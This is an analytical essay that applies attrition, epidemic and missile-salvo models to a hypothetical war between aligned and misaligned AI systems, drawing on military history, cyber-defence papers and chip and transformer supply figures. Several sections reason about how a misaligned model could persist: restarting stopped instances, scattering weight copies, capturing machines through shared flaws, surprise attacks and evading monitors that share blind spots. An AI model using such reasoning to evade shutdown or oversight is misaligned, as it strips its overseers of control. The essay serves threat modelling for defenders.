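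The economist Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, gives the condition for sides of unequal effectiveness. In the notation used here, A wins if

√α × A₀ + p/√β > √β × B₀ + q/√α

A higher α raises the value of A's starting force and lowers the value of B's production. In the example with k at 0.1, A would need to be about 22 per cent more effective than B to draw. In a war long enough that the starting forces hardly matter, A wins if αp² is greater than βq². Production is squared here, as numbers are under the square law, so a side that builds half as many units as its enemy needs units four times as effective to match it.

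### Japan's larger fleet

Vandenbroucke fitted these equations to the Pacific War, measuring forces in tons of shipping. Japan began with about 1.36 million tons of warships and the United States had 0.89 million tons in the Pacific, but the American economy was five times as large. The fitted model reproduces both sides' losses well and puts Japanese production at about 59,000 tons a month, far below American production.

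This supports the equations less than it seems to. Vandenbroucke had no monthly series for Japanese production, so he chose a constant rate that helped the model match the losses and brought the Japanese fleet to zero in the war's last month. He also let effectiveness change after the battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. Japanese effectiveness rose from 1.3 to 29.3 per cent a month, while American effectiveness fell from 4.1 to 0.9 per cent. He suggests good reasons for these changes, including suicide attacks, land-based aircraft and the arrival of many American transport ships that did little fighting. But a model that needs a twentyfold change in effectiveness near the end could not have forecast the war from its first three years. He also did not test whether another attrition law would have fitted as well.

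Vandenbroucke also models when a side gives up, by adding a limit to the losses each side will accept. He shows that a side with more production takes longer to reach its limit, because its extra units destroy enemies that would otherwise have kept attacking. Japan's leaders knew they would lose a long war and hoped that American losses would soon force a settlement, but American industry reduced their chances of that as well as their chances in a long war. In these equations, a side that cares a great deal about losses should commit more to the fight.

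### Winning the battles and losing the war

Reinforcements may also arrive only between battles. Suppose A's 600 units and B's 400 fight to the finish, and after each battle A gains 100 units and B gains 400. A wins the first three battles, with 447, 373 and 253 units left, and loses the fourth.

*Exploiting ecological non-trophic models in representations of warfare* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2019) finds something similar in a model of an outside force that fights insurgents. Both forces recruit up to a ceiling, and the outside force recruits less as the insurgents become fewer. In one case the outside force has better weapons and twice the insurgents' ceiling, and it wins every engagement. It then withdraws almost completely, the insurgents grow back faster than it can return, and it loses the war. Beyond a certain point, firing faster doesn't help the outside force,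 because the time needed to find targets limits how many insurgents it can hit.

The numbers in that model are invented, so it shows only that such a defeat is possible. An aligned side would be in danger if it shut down every misaligned instance it could find and then put its own instances back to other work while somebody still had a copy of the misaligned model.

### Affordable mass as a rate

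American defence officials use the term "affordable mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons, such as drones. Benitez (2026), in *From Slogan to Standard*, argues that a force has affordable mass only if it can replace its combat losses as fast as it is likely to suffer them, however many cheap weapons it has.

In 1944 the US Army Air Forces lost between 100 and 250 heavy bombers a month, but a single factory was building about 650 B-24s a month. The bombers were expensive, but they could be replaced. Today's US Air Force has only 187 F-22 fighters and cannot buy more, so commanders have to be careful with every one. Benitez discloses that he runs a company that makes low-cost drones, but his definition would also count against a cheap drone that its maker could not produce quickly.

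In the equations, Benitez's standard requires p to be at least βB. With 10 new units a day and k at 0.1, A meets it only against an enemy of 100 units or fewer. But a force can fall short of the standard and still win. With k at 0.2, A starts by losing 80 units a day and replacing 10, but wins because it destroys its attackers before it runs out of units. The standard is a better guide to long wars, in which neither side can quickly reduce the other's ability to inflict losses.

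### Stopped instances that restart

Some losses are temporary. The battleship *California* sank at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the US Navy raised it, repaired it and returned it to service in May 1944. Vandenbroucke counts the ship as a loss and later as a reinforcement. A stopped AI instance might return to service in minutes or hours.

Let C_A be the number of instances that A's hardware can run at once, and C_B the same for B. If a stopped instance takes an average time τ to restart, then

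dA/dt = −βB + (C_A − A)/τ

dB/dt = −αA + (C_B − B)/τ

C_A − A is the number of A's instances that are stopped, so a side restarts more instances per hour when more are stopped. In *Modelling War*, Bellany (1999) used equations of the same form for armies. He took the ceiling from ecology, where it is the largest population an environment can support.

Suppose α and β are both 0.1 an hour and τ is 2 hours. If A had 10 extra instances running, they would keep 2 more of B's instances out of action, since each stops 0.1 of B's instances an hour and each stop lasts 2 hours. With 2 fewer attackers, A would have another 0.4 of an instance running. Each effect is a fifth the size of the one before, so a small advantage stays small. If τ were 20 hours, the 10 extra instances would keep 20 of B's stopped, which would keep another 40 of A's running, and the advantage would keep growing.

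The change comes when αβτ² equals 1. The fight has a winner-takes-all tipping point only if

√(αβ) > 1/τ

This means that instances knock each other out faster than they restart. Below that point both sides keep some instances running, unless one has enough hardware to hold the other down. For A to do that, its full force must stop instances at least as fast as B can restart them:

α × C_A > C_B/τ

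With α at 0.1 and τ at 2 hours, this takes a lead in hardware of more than 5 to 1. At 3 to 1, with hardware for 300 instances against 100, the weaker side keeps about 42 running. The results for other restart times, with α and β still at 0.1 and both sides starting at full capacity, are as follows:

| Average restart time | Lead needed to hold the other side at zero | Running in the end, 600 against 400 | Running in the end, 900 against 100 |
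|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 to 1 | 593 and 390 | 899 and 85 |
| 2 hours | 5 to 1 | 542 and 292 | 900 and 0 |
| 5 hours | 2 to 1 | 533 and 133 | 900 and 0 |
| 20 hours | any lead | 600 and 0 | 900 and 0 |

Under the plain square law, a side with a 60:40 lead in compute wins outright, but if instances restart within a few hours, the same lead produces only a stalemate. The condition for keeping B suppressed depends on A's numbers rather than their square, as it would under the linear law. If B halves its restart time, A needs twice as many instances to keep it suppressed, the same increase as if B had doubled its hardware.

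Restart times also affect how much a surprise attack achieves. Suppose the misaligned side has 400 instances running and stops most of the aligned side's 600 before they can respond. If restarting takes 2 hours, the aligned side recovers to 542 instances. If restarting takes 20 hours, it recovers only if at least 200 of its instances are still running after the attack. With fewer, the misaligned side permanently prevents it from recovering.

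Loss counts are a poor measure of progress in a stalemate like this. With 542 aligned instances against 292 misaligned ones, the aligned side suffers about 29 stops an hour and the misaligned side about 54. Over a day, that is about 700 stops for a side with 600 instances and 1,300 for a side with 400, yet neither side is closer to defeat.

Even with none of its instances running, the smaller side in the 90:10 case could restart 50 an hour on its hardware, so the larger side would have to keep 500 instances attacking indefinitely to hold it at zero. If the smaller side is also hidden, as in Deitchman's guerrilla model, the larger side cannot hold it at zero, because searchers find fewer targets as targets become scarce. With the detection rate of 0.0001 from the earlier guerrilla example and a restart time of 2 hours, 900 aligned instances would leave about 85 of 100 hidden ones running.

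The two-hour restart time is an assumption, as nobody appears to have measured how quickly AI instances can be restarted during an attack. Loading a model onto a working machine may take only minutes, but if the attacker can use the same flaw again, the new copy will soon stop too. The effective restart time therefore includes finding and closing the flaw. If that takes days, a fight that looked like a stalemate could have a tipping point.

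### Stalemate in the First World War

Bellany thought stalemate was the normal condition of modern war. He estimated that on the Western Front each soldier put 0.32 enemies permanently out of action a year, and that armies filled 45 per cent of their unused capacity a year. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.71, and the model predicts a stalemate when this ratio is below 1. By the same figures, one side could have broken the stalemate if its ceiling on army size had been about 1.4 times the enemy's.

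The estimate is rough because Bellany had to assume that both sides were equally effective and supplied at the same rate, and he inferred the size of the French army at its peak from the British one. He also supports the model partly with J. Voevodsky's finding that armies in five wars grew quickly at first and then levelled off. The lecture notes *War Duration* object that Voevodsky found this pattern in each army separately, while Bellany derived it only for the two armies added together, and only if they were equally effective and equally well supplied.

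Bellany's explanation of how stalemates end doesn't depend on those figures. When the front is stable, a side can safely divert some of its effort to attacking the enemy's supplies, and a small change in the rate of supply or in the ceiling may break the stalemate. His main example is the Gulf War of 1990–91, in which an embargo and weeks of bombing cut off Iraq's army before the ground war began. He also points to the Falklands, where distance made it hard for either side to resupply and the war was short.

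### What counts as a permanent loss

For AI systems, too, the decisive losses would be the ones that lower C or prevent a restart. Stopping an instance does not do this, but four other kinds of loss can.

A destroyed chip lowers C until its owner replaces it. Attackers could destroy chips with missiles, or with software that damages the machines it runs on.

A data centre with working chips still needs electricity to run them. Cutting its supply may put it out of action for hours, and destroying its transformers may do so for years.

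A developer that rents its machines loses access to all of them if the cloud company closes its account. An operator can do the same to a misaligned model by refusing to restart it, which brings C_B to zero and leaves the machines intact for other models to use. This is the aligned side's easiest way to win, but it works only on hardware whose operator is willing and able to act.

A model's weights are its internal parameters, stored as a file. While one copy survives, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model again. If the last copy is lost, the developer has to train a new model.

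An aligned developer can guard against losing its model's weights by storing copies in many places, although each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal them. A misaligned model that has spread is hard to eliminate because searchers must find every copy. If there are ten copies and they have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they have only a 35 per cent chance of finding them all.

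Even rare permanent losses could decide a fight that would otherwise be a stalemate. In the 60:40 case with a restart time of 2 hours, if one successful attack in a hundred destroys the machine, the aligned side destroys more machines than it loses because it has more attackers running. After about 24 days it has hardware for 515 instances and the misaligned side for 103, which is the 5 to 1 lead it needs. If every stopped instance were a permanent loss, the same fight would last eight hours. The side with more compute wins either way, but when permanent losses are rare, the other side has more than three weeks to hide, negotiate or get help.

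### How fast the hardware comes back

New chips would arrive too late for a fight of that length. Taiwanese manufacturers said in November 2026 that new orders for Nvidia's B300, one of its most powerful AI chips, would take 26 to 40 weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*). The wait for the larger GB300 systems was 14 to 26 weeks. Other parts can take longer, and one supplier of circuit boards cites waits of up to 30 months for some orders (TechRadar, 2026, *First RAM, now circuit boards*).

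Benitez worries that arms factories will lose capacity without steady demand in peacetime. AI chip makers have the opposite problem, because ordinary customers already want more chips than the factories can make. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has indicated supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027. A side that lost its chips would therefore have little spare production to replace them.

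Power equipment takes even longer to replace. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, an investors' newsletter, 2026) cites a survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive and the units that connect power stations to the grid took 144. A data centre's building takes about two years to construct. Before the pandemic, the wait for transformers was 12 to 16 weeks, according to 赵 in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026). 赵 adds that American supply is fragile because the US imports about 80 per cent of its large power transformers and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores.

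The shortage may get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect the supply of transformers and similar equipment to fall well behind American demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, 2026). Tuddenham (2026) notes in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and that a trade disruption would raise the shortfall of transformers to 25 per cent. A war between AI systems could well cause such a disruption.

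These figures are waiting times for ordinary customers, who spend much of the wait in a queue. A government could move its own orders to the front or seize equipment bound for other buyers. A side can replace a lost chip fastest with one it already owns and is using for something else. If a company ran its fighting instances on 6 per cent of its hardware, the share AI 2027 projected for a leading company's superintelligent instances, it could lose all of those machines and replace them many times over, provided the same attack didn't work on the rest.

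## Cyber conflict: captured machines and epidemic models

A side can replace lost machines by capturing the enemy's and running its own model on them. Each capture changes the difference between the two sides' machine counts by two, because one side loses a machine and the other gains it.

### Machines that change sides

Suppose that attacks are aimed and that attackers capture every machine they remove. Each side then gains whatever the other loses:

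dA/dt = αA − βB

dB/dt = βB − αA

The total, A + B, stays fixed. A grows if αA is greater than βB, and every machine it takes raises αA and lowers βB, so it keeps growing until it has every machine. The fighting strengths are therefore αA and βB, each proportional to the side's size. When aimed attacks destroy their targets instead, fighting strength is proportional to the square of size.

In the running example, if each machine captures 0.1 enemy machines an hour, A at first captures 60 machines an hour and loses 40. A holds all 1,000 after about eight hours. Under the square law the fight also takes about eight hours, but A ends with 447 machines. To win, B's machines must be more than 1.5 times as effective as A's, compared with 2.25 times under the square law.

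Numbers count for less because a large force no longer gets any benefit from being able to absorb losses. When attacks destroy machines, the winner is the side that loses the smaller fraction of its force per hour. When attacks capture them, the winner is the side that takes more machines per hour than it loses, whatever fraction of its force that is. In Bracken's equations, where p is the power of the enemy's numbers and q the power of a side's own, this changes the size exponent from 1 + p − q to p − q. Capture therefore lowers it by exactly one under every law in the family:

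| How losses arise | p | q | Exponent with destruction | Exponent with capture | 600 against 400 with capture, equal effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed attack | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A takes all 1,000 |
| Attack by chance contact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The split stays at 600 to 400 |
| Duels on a fixed front | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The split stays at 600 to 400 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | The split drifts to 500 each |

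The last row describes the case where each machine is lost at a constant rate, regardless of how few attackers there are. The larger side then loses more machines because it has more of them, and the smaller side catches up.

Real attacks would probably destroy some machines and capture others. A captured machine is useful only if the captor can run its own model on it, and the owner may wipe it or cut its power first. If, under aimed attack, each side captured half of the machines the other lost and destroyed the rest, A would finish with 669 machines. B would have to be about 1.7 times as effective as A to draw.

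### Contests that spread by contact

If attackers have to try machines at random, as they would against hidden systems, the number of captures depends on how often the two sides meet:

dA/dt = (α − β)AB

Only the sign of α − β decides the winner. In *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense*, Lu, Xu and Yi (2016) use this equation to model a contest between malicious software and "white" worms, which spread in the same way but clean the machines they reach. Welchia, a real worm, was written to remove the Blaster worm from infected computers. In their model, the more powerful side takes the whole network from any starting point, and if the sides are equally powerful, the split never changes.

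Starting numbers still affect how long this takes. Suppose an aligned machine surrounded only by enemies would capture 0.1 machines an hour, and a misaligned one 0.11. If the aligned side starts with 600 machines and the misaligned side with 400, their numbers are equal after about 40 hours, and the misaligned side holds all but one machine after a month. If the misaligned side started with only one of the 1,000 machines, it would take about two months to capture all but one.

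A side with only one machine could easily lose it before capturing another. If each capture is a matter of chance, that side has only a 1 in 11 chance of ever taking over the network. If the sides are equally effective, each capture is as likely to go one way as the other, and the split changes at random until one side has every machine. Each side's chance of winning would then equal its share of the machines, so the aligned side's would be 60 per cent, far below the near-certainty that the square law gives.

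The starting split can matter again when a defender wants to limit both the power of its white worms and the number of machines in enemy hands. Lu and colleagues study this case against an attacker whose power is fixed. In their example, a defender that holds less than about 15 per cent of the network should stop relying on white worms and look for another kind of defence. Between 15 and 85 per cent, it should use them at full power. Above 85 per cent, it should use less power and let its share fall back to 85. Extra power helps only when machines from opposing sides meet, which seldom happens when one side holds nearly all of them.

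### Combat-power functions and the return of numbers

The contact equation assumes that two attackers are twice as dangerous to a machine as one. *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (Xu, Lu and Li, 2013) drops that assumption. It describes each side's strength with a "combat-power function", which gives the rate at which that side captures a machine, depending on the share of the machine's neighbours it already holds. A linear function gives the contact equation. The paper studies nonlinear functions, including some with a threshold below which those neighbours have little or no effect.

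Suppose the aligned side can retake a machine only if it holds more than a certain share of that machine's neighbours. If every machine's neighbours are a fair sample of the whole network, an aligned side with 60 per cent of the machines wins if the threshold is 55 per cent and loses if it is 65 per cent. Aimed capture has a similar tipping point, at half the machines when the two sides are equally effective.

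Position can matter as well as numbers when there is a threshold. Xu and colleagues found that starting on the best-connected machines helps a side a lot if a few machines have most of the connections, but only a little if the connections are random. A side strong enough to remove the threshold cleans up the whole network, whatever its layout.

Whether AI systems would face thresholds like these depends on how machines defend themselves. A threshold is plausible if a machine can fend off one attacker at a time but not several, or if neighbouring machines monitor each other and vote to isolate suspect ones. Xu and colleagues compared their simplified equations with simulations and found closer agreement when machines had more connections. They did not estimate any of the curves from a real network.

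### Infection and recovery

Most mathematical work on malicious software borrows from the study of disease, and Mangel (2025), in *Fighting the Virus*, is a recent book-length case for doing so. The basic model divides N machines into three groups. Susceptible machines (S) are open to infection, infected machines (I) spread it, and recovered machines (R) are clean and immune. If c is the rate at which an infected machine infects others when all of them are susceptible, and g is the rate at which infected machines recover, then

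dS/dt = −cSI/N

dI/dt = cSI/N − gI

dR/dt = gI

The number of infected machines rises while cS/N is greater than g. At the start nearly every machine is susceptible, so an outbreak grows only if c/g is above 1. This ratio is the reproduction number, the average number of machines that the first infected machine infects. If c is 0.3 an hour and g is 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and the infection eventually reaches about 58 per cent of the network. If the defender doubles the recovery rate, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Patching a third of the machines in advance would also prevent it.

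The reproduction number doesn't depend on the number of machines, so a network of 600 is no safer than one of 60. More compute helps a defender only if the defender uses it to slow the spread or speed up recovery.

*Cyber Power Through Propagation Control* (Carpenter, 2026) adapts the model to intrusions into an organisation's network. It adds one group for machines that the intruder has entered but not yet used to spread further, and another for machines that the defender has isolated. The reproduction number becomes the rate of spread divided by the sum of the rates of isolation and repair. An intruder that waits before spreading further slows the campaign but doesn't change whether it grows. Segmenting the network and limiting what each account can do reduce the rate of spread, and faster response increases the rate of isolation.

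Carpenter presents this as theory and does not test it against data. He calls the reproduction number a property of the network, not of the attacker, but also accepts that better techniques raise the rate of spread. A network that could contain today's intruders might therefore fail to contain a more capable AI system.

Recovery also changes the capture equations. Suppose that aligned operators own all the hardware and can wipe captured machines at a rate g. The contact equation for the misaligned side becomes

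dB/dt = (β − α)AB − gB

If (β − α)N is less than g, the misaligned side disappears, even though its software is better at capturing machines. If (β − α)N is twice g, the misaligned side ends up with half the machines, whether it started with 400 or 4. As with instances that restart quickly, the result is a stalemate that doesn't depend on the starting split.

### Malware during a shooting war

Malicious software can also help decide a physical battle without capturing anything. *Lanchester for Cyber* (Schramm and Gaver, 2013) combines the square law with an epidemic model. One force both shoots at the other and infects it. Infected units stay in the fight but do less damage, and patched units pass the patch on to those they meet. The infection affects the outcome only by lowering the infected side's average effectiveness.

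In the running example, a draw requires A's effectiveness to fall to 44 per cent of B's. If an infected unit fights at a tenth of its normal effectiveness, about 62 per cent of A's units would have to stay infected throughout the battle. A much smaller infection would reverse a 51:49 lead.

Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the effects of cyber operations on kinetic battles*, gives both sides the ability to infect. Two identical forces of 1,000 fight to a draw, but if one starts with a single infected unit, it clearly loses. Starting with 50 or 500 infected units makes little difference beyond that, because in these examples the infection spreads far faster than the shooting kills. When both sides start with one infected unit and one side has 13 per cent more units, patching about 44 per cent more slowly cancels the larger side's lead, but making the infection spread through it 160 times faster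 does not. If an infection already reaches almost every unit early in the battle, spreading faster adds little harm, whereas slower patching makes the harm last longer.

Those results depend on a few chosen values. In *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, Draeger and Öttl (2018) instead drew values at random, including Bracken's p and q, and simulated 7,150 battles for each of several kinds of conflict. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible force, the side that would have won without malware finished ahead by an average of 0.37 when neither side used malware, 0.34 when both did, and 0.43 when only that side did. Malware on both sides reduced the average lead only slightly, but it changed the winner in a significant share of the battles.

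Timing explains two of Draeger and Öttl's more surprising results. The most aggressive malware is not always the best choice, because the infection may peak before the battle and give the enemy time to recover. Early countermeasures can also backfire if they delay the peak until the fighting is heaviest. Draeger and Öttl had no real battles to compare with their model and chose the ranges of values themselves, so their averages show what is possible but do not predict how often it would happen.

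### A model checked against real intrusions

Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, compared part of their model with real data. They built the model at CNA, an American research organisation, with funding from the US Navy. Each side sends teams into the other's network while its own defensive tools look for intruders. A team earns points by reaching a valuable location. If the defender detects and ejects a team, it has to start again with a new weapon, which may be software or a set of techniques.

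If a defender has the same chance of detecting an intruder at every check, most intrusions should end early and a few should last a very long time. Spey and Rogozinski looked for this pattern in 1,301 intrusions from a public database, each recorded as lasting at least a day. They fitted separate curves to the durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years, with R² values between 0.79 and 0.95. The test is modest because the database covers only intrusions that were eventually detected, each group had its own curve, and many other processes would produce the same shape. The test also does not show which side would win a cyber conflict.

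The model implies that a long intrusion must be one-sided. To last an average of two years against a check every working day, intruders must escape detection in 99.77 per cent of checks. If the defender has 100 equally good tools, each one catches the intruder about once in 44,000 checks.

Spey and Rogozinski conclude that defenders with many tools should improve them instead of adding more, since an eleventh tool helps no more than improving each of the first ten by 10 per cent. Each added tool does bring a smaller percentage gain than the last, but the absolute gain barely shrinks as long as each tool's chance of success is low, so 20 tools detect an intruder almost twice as often as 10. A defender that used extra compute to run more monitors would therefore detect almost proportionately more intrusions, provided that the monitors missed different things. Copies of one AI model might all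 miss the same things.

Losses in this model are also shared. If a defender learns to recognise a weapon, the defender ejects every team using it, and the weapon is useless from then on. A side with two teams does as well with three weapons as with fifty, as long as it doesn't run out of weapons.

Attrition was a poor strategy. Between equally skilled sides, the best plan was to ignore the enemy's weapons and tools and go straight for the points. Spey and Rogozinski acknowledge that this result comes partly from the scoring, because points decide the winner and a side never loses the ones it has earned. In a fight over compute, each side would be trying to capture machines, which the enemy could take back. But if AI systems were instead trying to take money or model weights from each other's networks, they might make little effort to wear each other down.

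### Shared flaws, patches and barriers

All the capture equations assume that machines are captured one at a time, at steady rates. This assumption fails when a flaw in widely used software exposes many machines at once, or when a patch protects them all at once.

Suppose the misaligned side has 400 machines and the aligned side has 600. The misaligned side finds a flaw that lets each of its machines capture one enemy machine every ten hours, and the aligned side can't yet respond. Captured machines join the attack, so the misaligned side grows by about 10 per cent an hour. It draws level after 2.2 hours and has all 1,000 machines after about nine. If it destroyed machines at the same rate instead, it would draw level after five hours, so capture leaves the defender less than half as much time to find and fix the flaw before the sides are equal.

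Schramm and Dimitrov (2012), in *Differential Equation Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics*, model an infection that spreads freely until one of the defender's monitors detects it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 machines have monitors, and each monitor on an infected machine has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the infection in each round. An infection of 20 machines reaches one monitor on average, and one monitor gives a 50 per cent chance of discovery in that round. An infection of 100 machines reaches five on average, which together give a 97 per cent chance. The defender is therefore likely to discover a fast infection only after it has reached dozens of machines.

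After a flaw is discovered, each machine in their model has a fixed chance of installing the patch in each round. If that chance is 10 per cent an hour, half the machines are still exposed after about six and a half hours. A developer that controlled every copy of its model could update them much faster, perhaps all at once. The misaligned side's effectiveness would then fall to zero, and the split would stay the same until that side found another flaw. A constant β would describe such a contest badly, because the contest would move in sudden jumps.

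Barriers between parts of a network can prevent massed attacks, but they also make the outcome depend on where each side's machines are. Suppose the 1,000 machines are divided into ten closed segments of 100, and the misaligned side has 60 machines in each of six segments and 10 in each of the other four, for a total of 400. If aimed capture decides each segment separately, the misaligned side wins six segments and the aligned side wins four, so the aligned side falls from 600 machines to 400. The aligned side would have captured every machine if there had been no barriers, but it would lose its remaining 400 if the barriers came down only after the local fights had ended.

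Segments help the aligned side most if it starts with a majority in nearly all of them. If the misaligned side's 400 machines were spread evenly across the ten segments, it would lose every segment. If all 400 were in four segments, it would keep those four but could not take any others.

### Whether more compute finds more flaws

If one flaw is enough to decide the conflict, the side that finds it first wins. In the running example, the aligned side has a 60 per cent chance of being first if each side's search speed is proportional to its compute and the exact moment of discovery is random. That chance is closer to even if search speed grows more slowly than compute.

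The experiments on AI agents described earlier imply that performance rises with compute to a power of between 0.13 and 0.65, depending on the task. If search speed followed similar powers, the side with more compute would have these chances of finding the flaw first:

| Power to which compute raises search speed | Chance at 60:40 | Chance at 90:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportionate) | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
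| 0.65 | 57 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 0.4 | 54 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 0.13 | 51 per cent | 57 per cent |

None of those experiments measured a race to find unknown flaws in a defended network, so the table gives only a sense of scale. It also does not account for tasks that require a minimum budget, where a side with less cannot succeed.

A longer contest favours the side with more compute. Suppose search speed is proportional to compute and one side has 60 per cent of the total. That side has a 60 per cent chance of finding the first flaw, a 73 per cent chance of being first to find five, and about a 98 per cent chance of being first to find fifty. If search speed instead grows as compute to the power of 0.4, its chance of being first to fifty is still about 79 per cent. A single decisive attack therefore gives the side with less compute its best chance, so the side with more should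 try to ensure that no single flaw is decisive.

Evidence on defence is weaker, because the defensive tasks in those experiments involved investigating past intrusions, not repairing software. A defender also needs to be more thorough than an attacker. Suppose the aligned side has fixed 90 per cent of the flaws in its software and the misaligned side finds ten flaws at random. The chance that all ten have been fixed is only 35 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent if the aligned side has fixed 95 per cent, and to 90 per cent if it has fixed 99 per cent.

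However, the attacker probably would not find flaws at random. If both sides used similar models, they would tend to find and miss the same flaws, so a defender that searched first would have fixed most of what the attacker could find. A misaligned model that had learned to search differently would be more dangerous, even with much less compute.

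## Physical conflict: drones, missiles and data centres

A side that cannot break into the enemy's machines could try to blow them up. In some ways, weapons under AI direction seem to suit the square law better than soldiers do. Drones that share sensor data can find targets quickly and avoid wasting shots on targets that other drones have already hit. They also don't take cover when shot at.

Many drones now in use break Lanchester's assumption that a side loses units only to enemy fire. A rifleman who hits one enemy can go on to the next, but a one-way attack drone destroys itself along with its target. Such a drone is more like a bullet than a soldier, so the units to count are the people and vehicles that launch it.

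### RAND's case for numbers

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), published by RAND in January 2026, applies the square law to uncrewed aircraft. It examines quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence.

ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a study that puts the lethality advantage of Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over the American P-51 in 1945 at about 9 to 1. Under the square law, P-51s would have offset this advantage by outnumbering Me 262s three to one, since 3² is 9. The study suggests that no side is likely to get a much bigger advantage in quality over an advanced opponent.

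It then describes a hypothetical battle between 300 superior autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper aircraft. If each fighter is nine times as effective as a cheaper aircraft, the fighters' strength under the square law is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheaper force has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and wins with about 304 aircraft left. Under the linear law the strengths are 2,700 and 950, and the superior fighters win with about 194 left. The cheaper force wins only if the exponent on force size is above 1.9.

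Horwood and colleagues found much lower exponents in real air wars, from 0.8 to 1.3 for the Battle of Britain and the Pacific war. Even at 1.3, the cheaper force would need about 1,630 aircraft to match the 300. AI-directed aircraft might coordinate better than pilots did in 1940, which could raise the exponent, but it would have to rise a long way for the study's example to hold.

The cost comparison is more persuasive. ScienceBlog reports that China's crewed J-20 would cost about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and its owner could store it for years like a missile. The price of 300 J-20s would buy about 1,410 robotic fighters. If a J-20 were nine times as effective, the robotic fighters would win at any exponent above about 1.4. If a J-20 were only four times as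 effective, that threshold would fall to 0.9. So RAND's preference for cheap aircraft could be right even though air combat doesn't follow the square law, as long as the gap in quality is modest.

The study's findings on hiding are harder to reconcile with the square law it uses, which assumes that every unit can find a target. The study predicts that AI will make deception much more systematic through what it calls "fog of war machines", which would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. The linear law would be a better guide if both sides hid well, and Deitchman's guerrilla equations would be better if only one did.

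The study also argues that more computing power will not necessarily defeat deception, because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weak by itself, since a commander rarely needs a perfect answer and approximate methods often work well. The study makes a simpler and stronger point that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

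The study predicts that AI will help defenders in cyber conflict by writing software with fewer flaws. But an AI system that monitors a network is also a target, and an attacker who takes it over may gain access to everything it protects. A software flaw could also ground most of the 950 cheap aircraft if they all run the same software.

### Hughes's salvo model

Rifle fire does a little damage all the time. Missiles arrive together, each can do great damage, and the defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, thought that Lanchester's equations missed all this, and proposed a different model. In *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992), the number of A's units that one enemy salvo puts out of action is

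(βB − xA) / h

Here β is the number of well-aimed missiles that each B unit fires, whereas in Lanchester's equations it is a rate. Each A unit shoots down x missiles, and h is the number of hits needed to put an A unit out of action. Losses cannot be less than zero or more than the number of units present. B's losses follow the same formula with the sides exchanged.

Suppose 12 aligned ships fight 8 misaligned ones, the same 3 to 2 ratio as 600 instances against 400. Each ship fires 3 missiles, can intercept 2, and is out of action after one hit. The 8 ships fire 24 missiles, and the 12 intercept all of them. The 12 ships fire 36 missiles, and the 8 intercept 16, leaving 20, which is more than enough to hit all 8 ships. The larger side destroys the smaller without losing a ship, whereas under the square law it would lose about 3 of its 12.

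If the 8 ships strike first while the larger side's defences are switched off, their 24 missiles are enough to hit each of the 12 ships twice, and the larger side loses its whole fleet before firing.

In the salvo model, a larger fleet has more missiles and interceptors, and the enemy has to hit more ships to destroy it. In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) concluded that having more ships is the most consistently useful advantage. To match a fleet twice as large, each ship in the smaller fleet has to fire twice as many missiles, intercept twice as many and survive twice as many hits. If neither side can intercept anything, a single salvo works like one step of the square law.

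The larger side's advantage is fragile, however, when ships can fire many more missiles than they can stop. In the next table, only the number of missiles each ship fires changes, and the larger side's defences work in every case.

| Missiles per ship | Both sides fire at once | The 8 ships fire first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 12 win and lose none | The 12 win and lose none |
| 4 | The 12 win with 4 left | The 8 win and lose none |
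| 5 | Both sides lose every ship | The 8 win and lose none |

With 4 missiles per ship, the smaller side's first salvo leaves the larger side with 4 of its 12 ships. Those 4 fire 16 missiles, the smaller side's 8 ships intercept them all, and their second salvo destroys the remaining 4. Hughes calls this kind of situation unstable, because the side with more combat power may not win. His remedy was tougher ships. If each ship could take one hit and keep fighting, the first salvo would put only 4 of the 12 out of action, and the other 8 would fire enough missiles to destroy the enemy.

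Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, expressed the difference between salvo warfare and Lanchester's model as a "law". According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991), the law is that salvo exchanges are pulses of combat power rather than continuous attrition.

Evidence for the model is limited, as Hughes acknowledged, because fleets had never fought each other with modern missiles. He relied partly on a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, which tested simple equations for continuous and salvo fire against historical naval battles. The equations reproduced the results well when Beall entered what had actually happened, including which ships fired, when they opened fire, what they aimed at and how often they hit. Hughes wrote that no model, however detailed, could have predicted the battles without those facts. The salvo equations can therefore show why surprise matters,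 but they can't predict which side will achieve it.

### Drones over Ukraine

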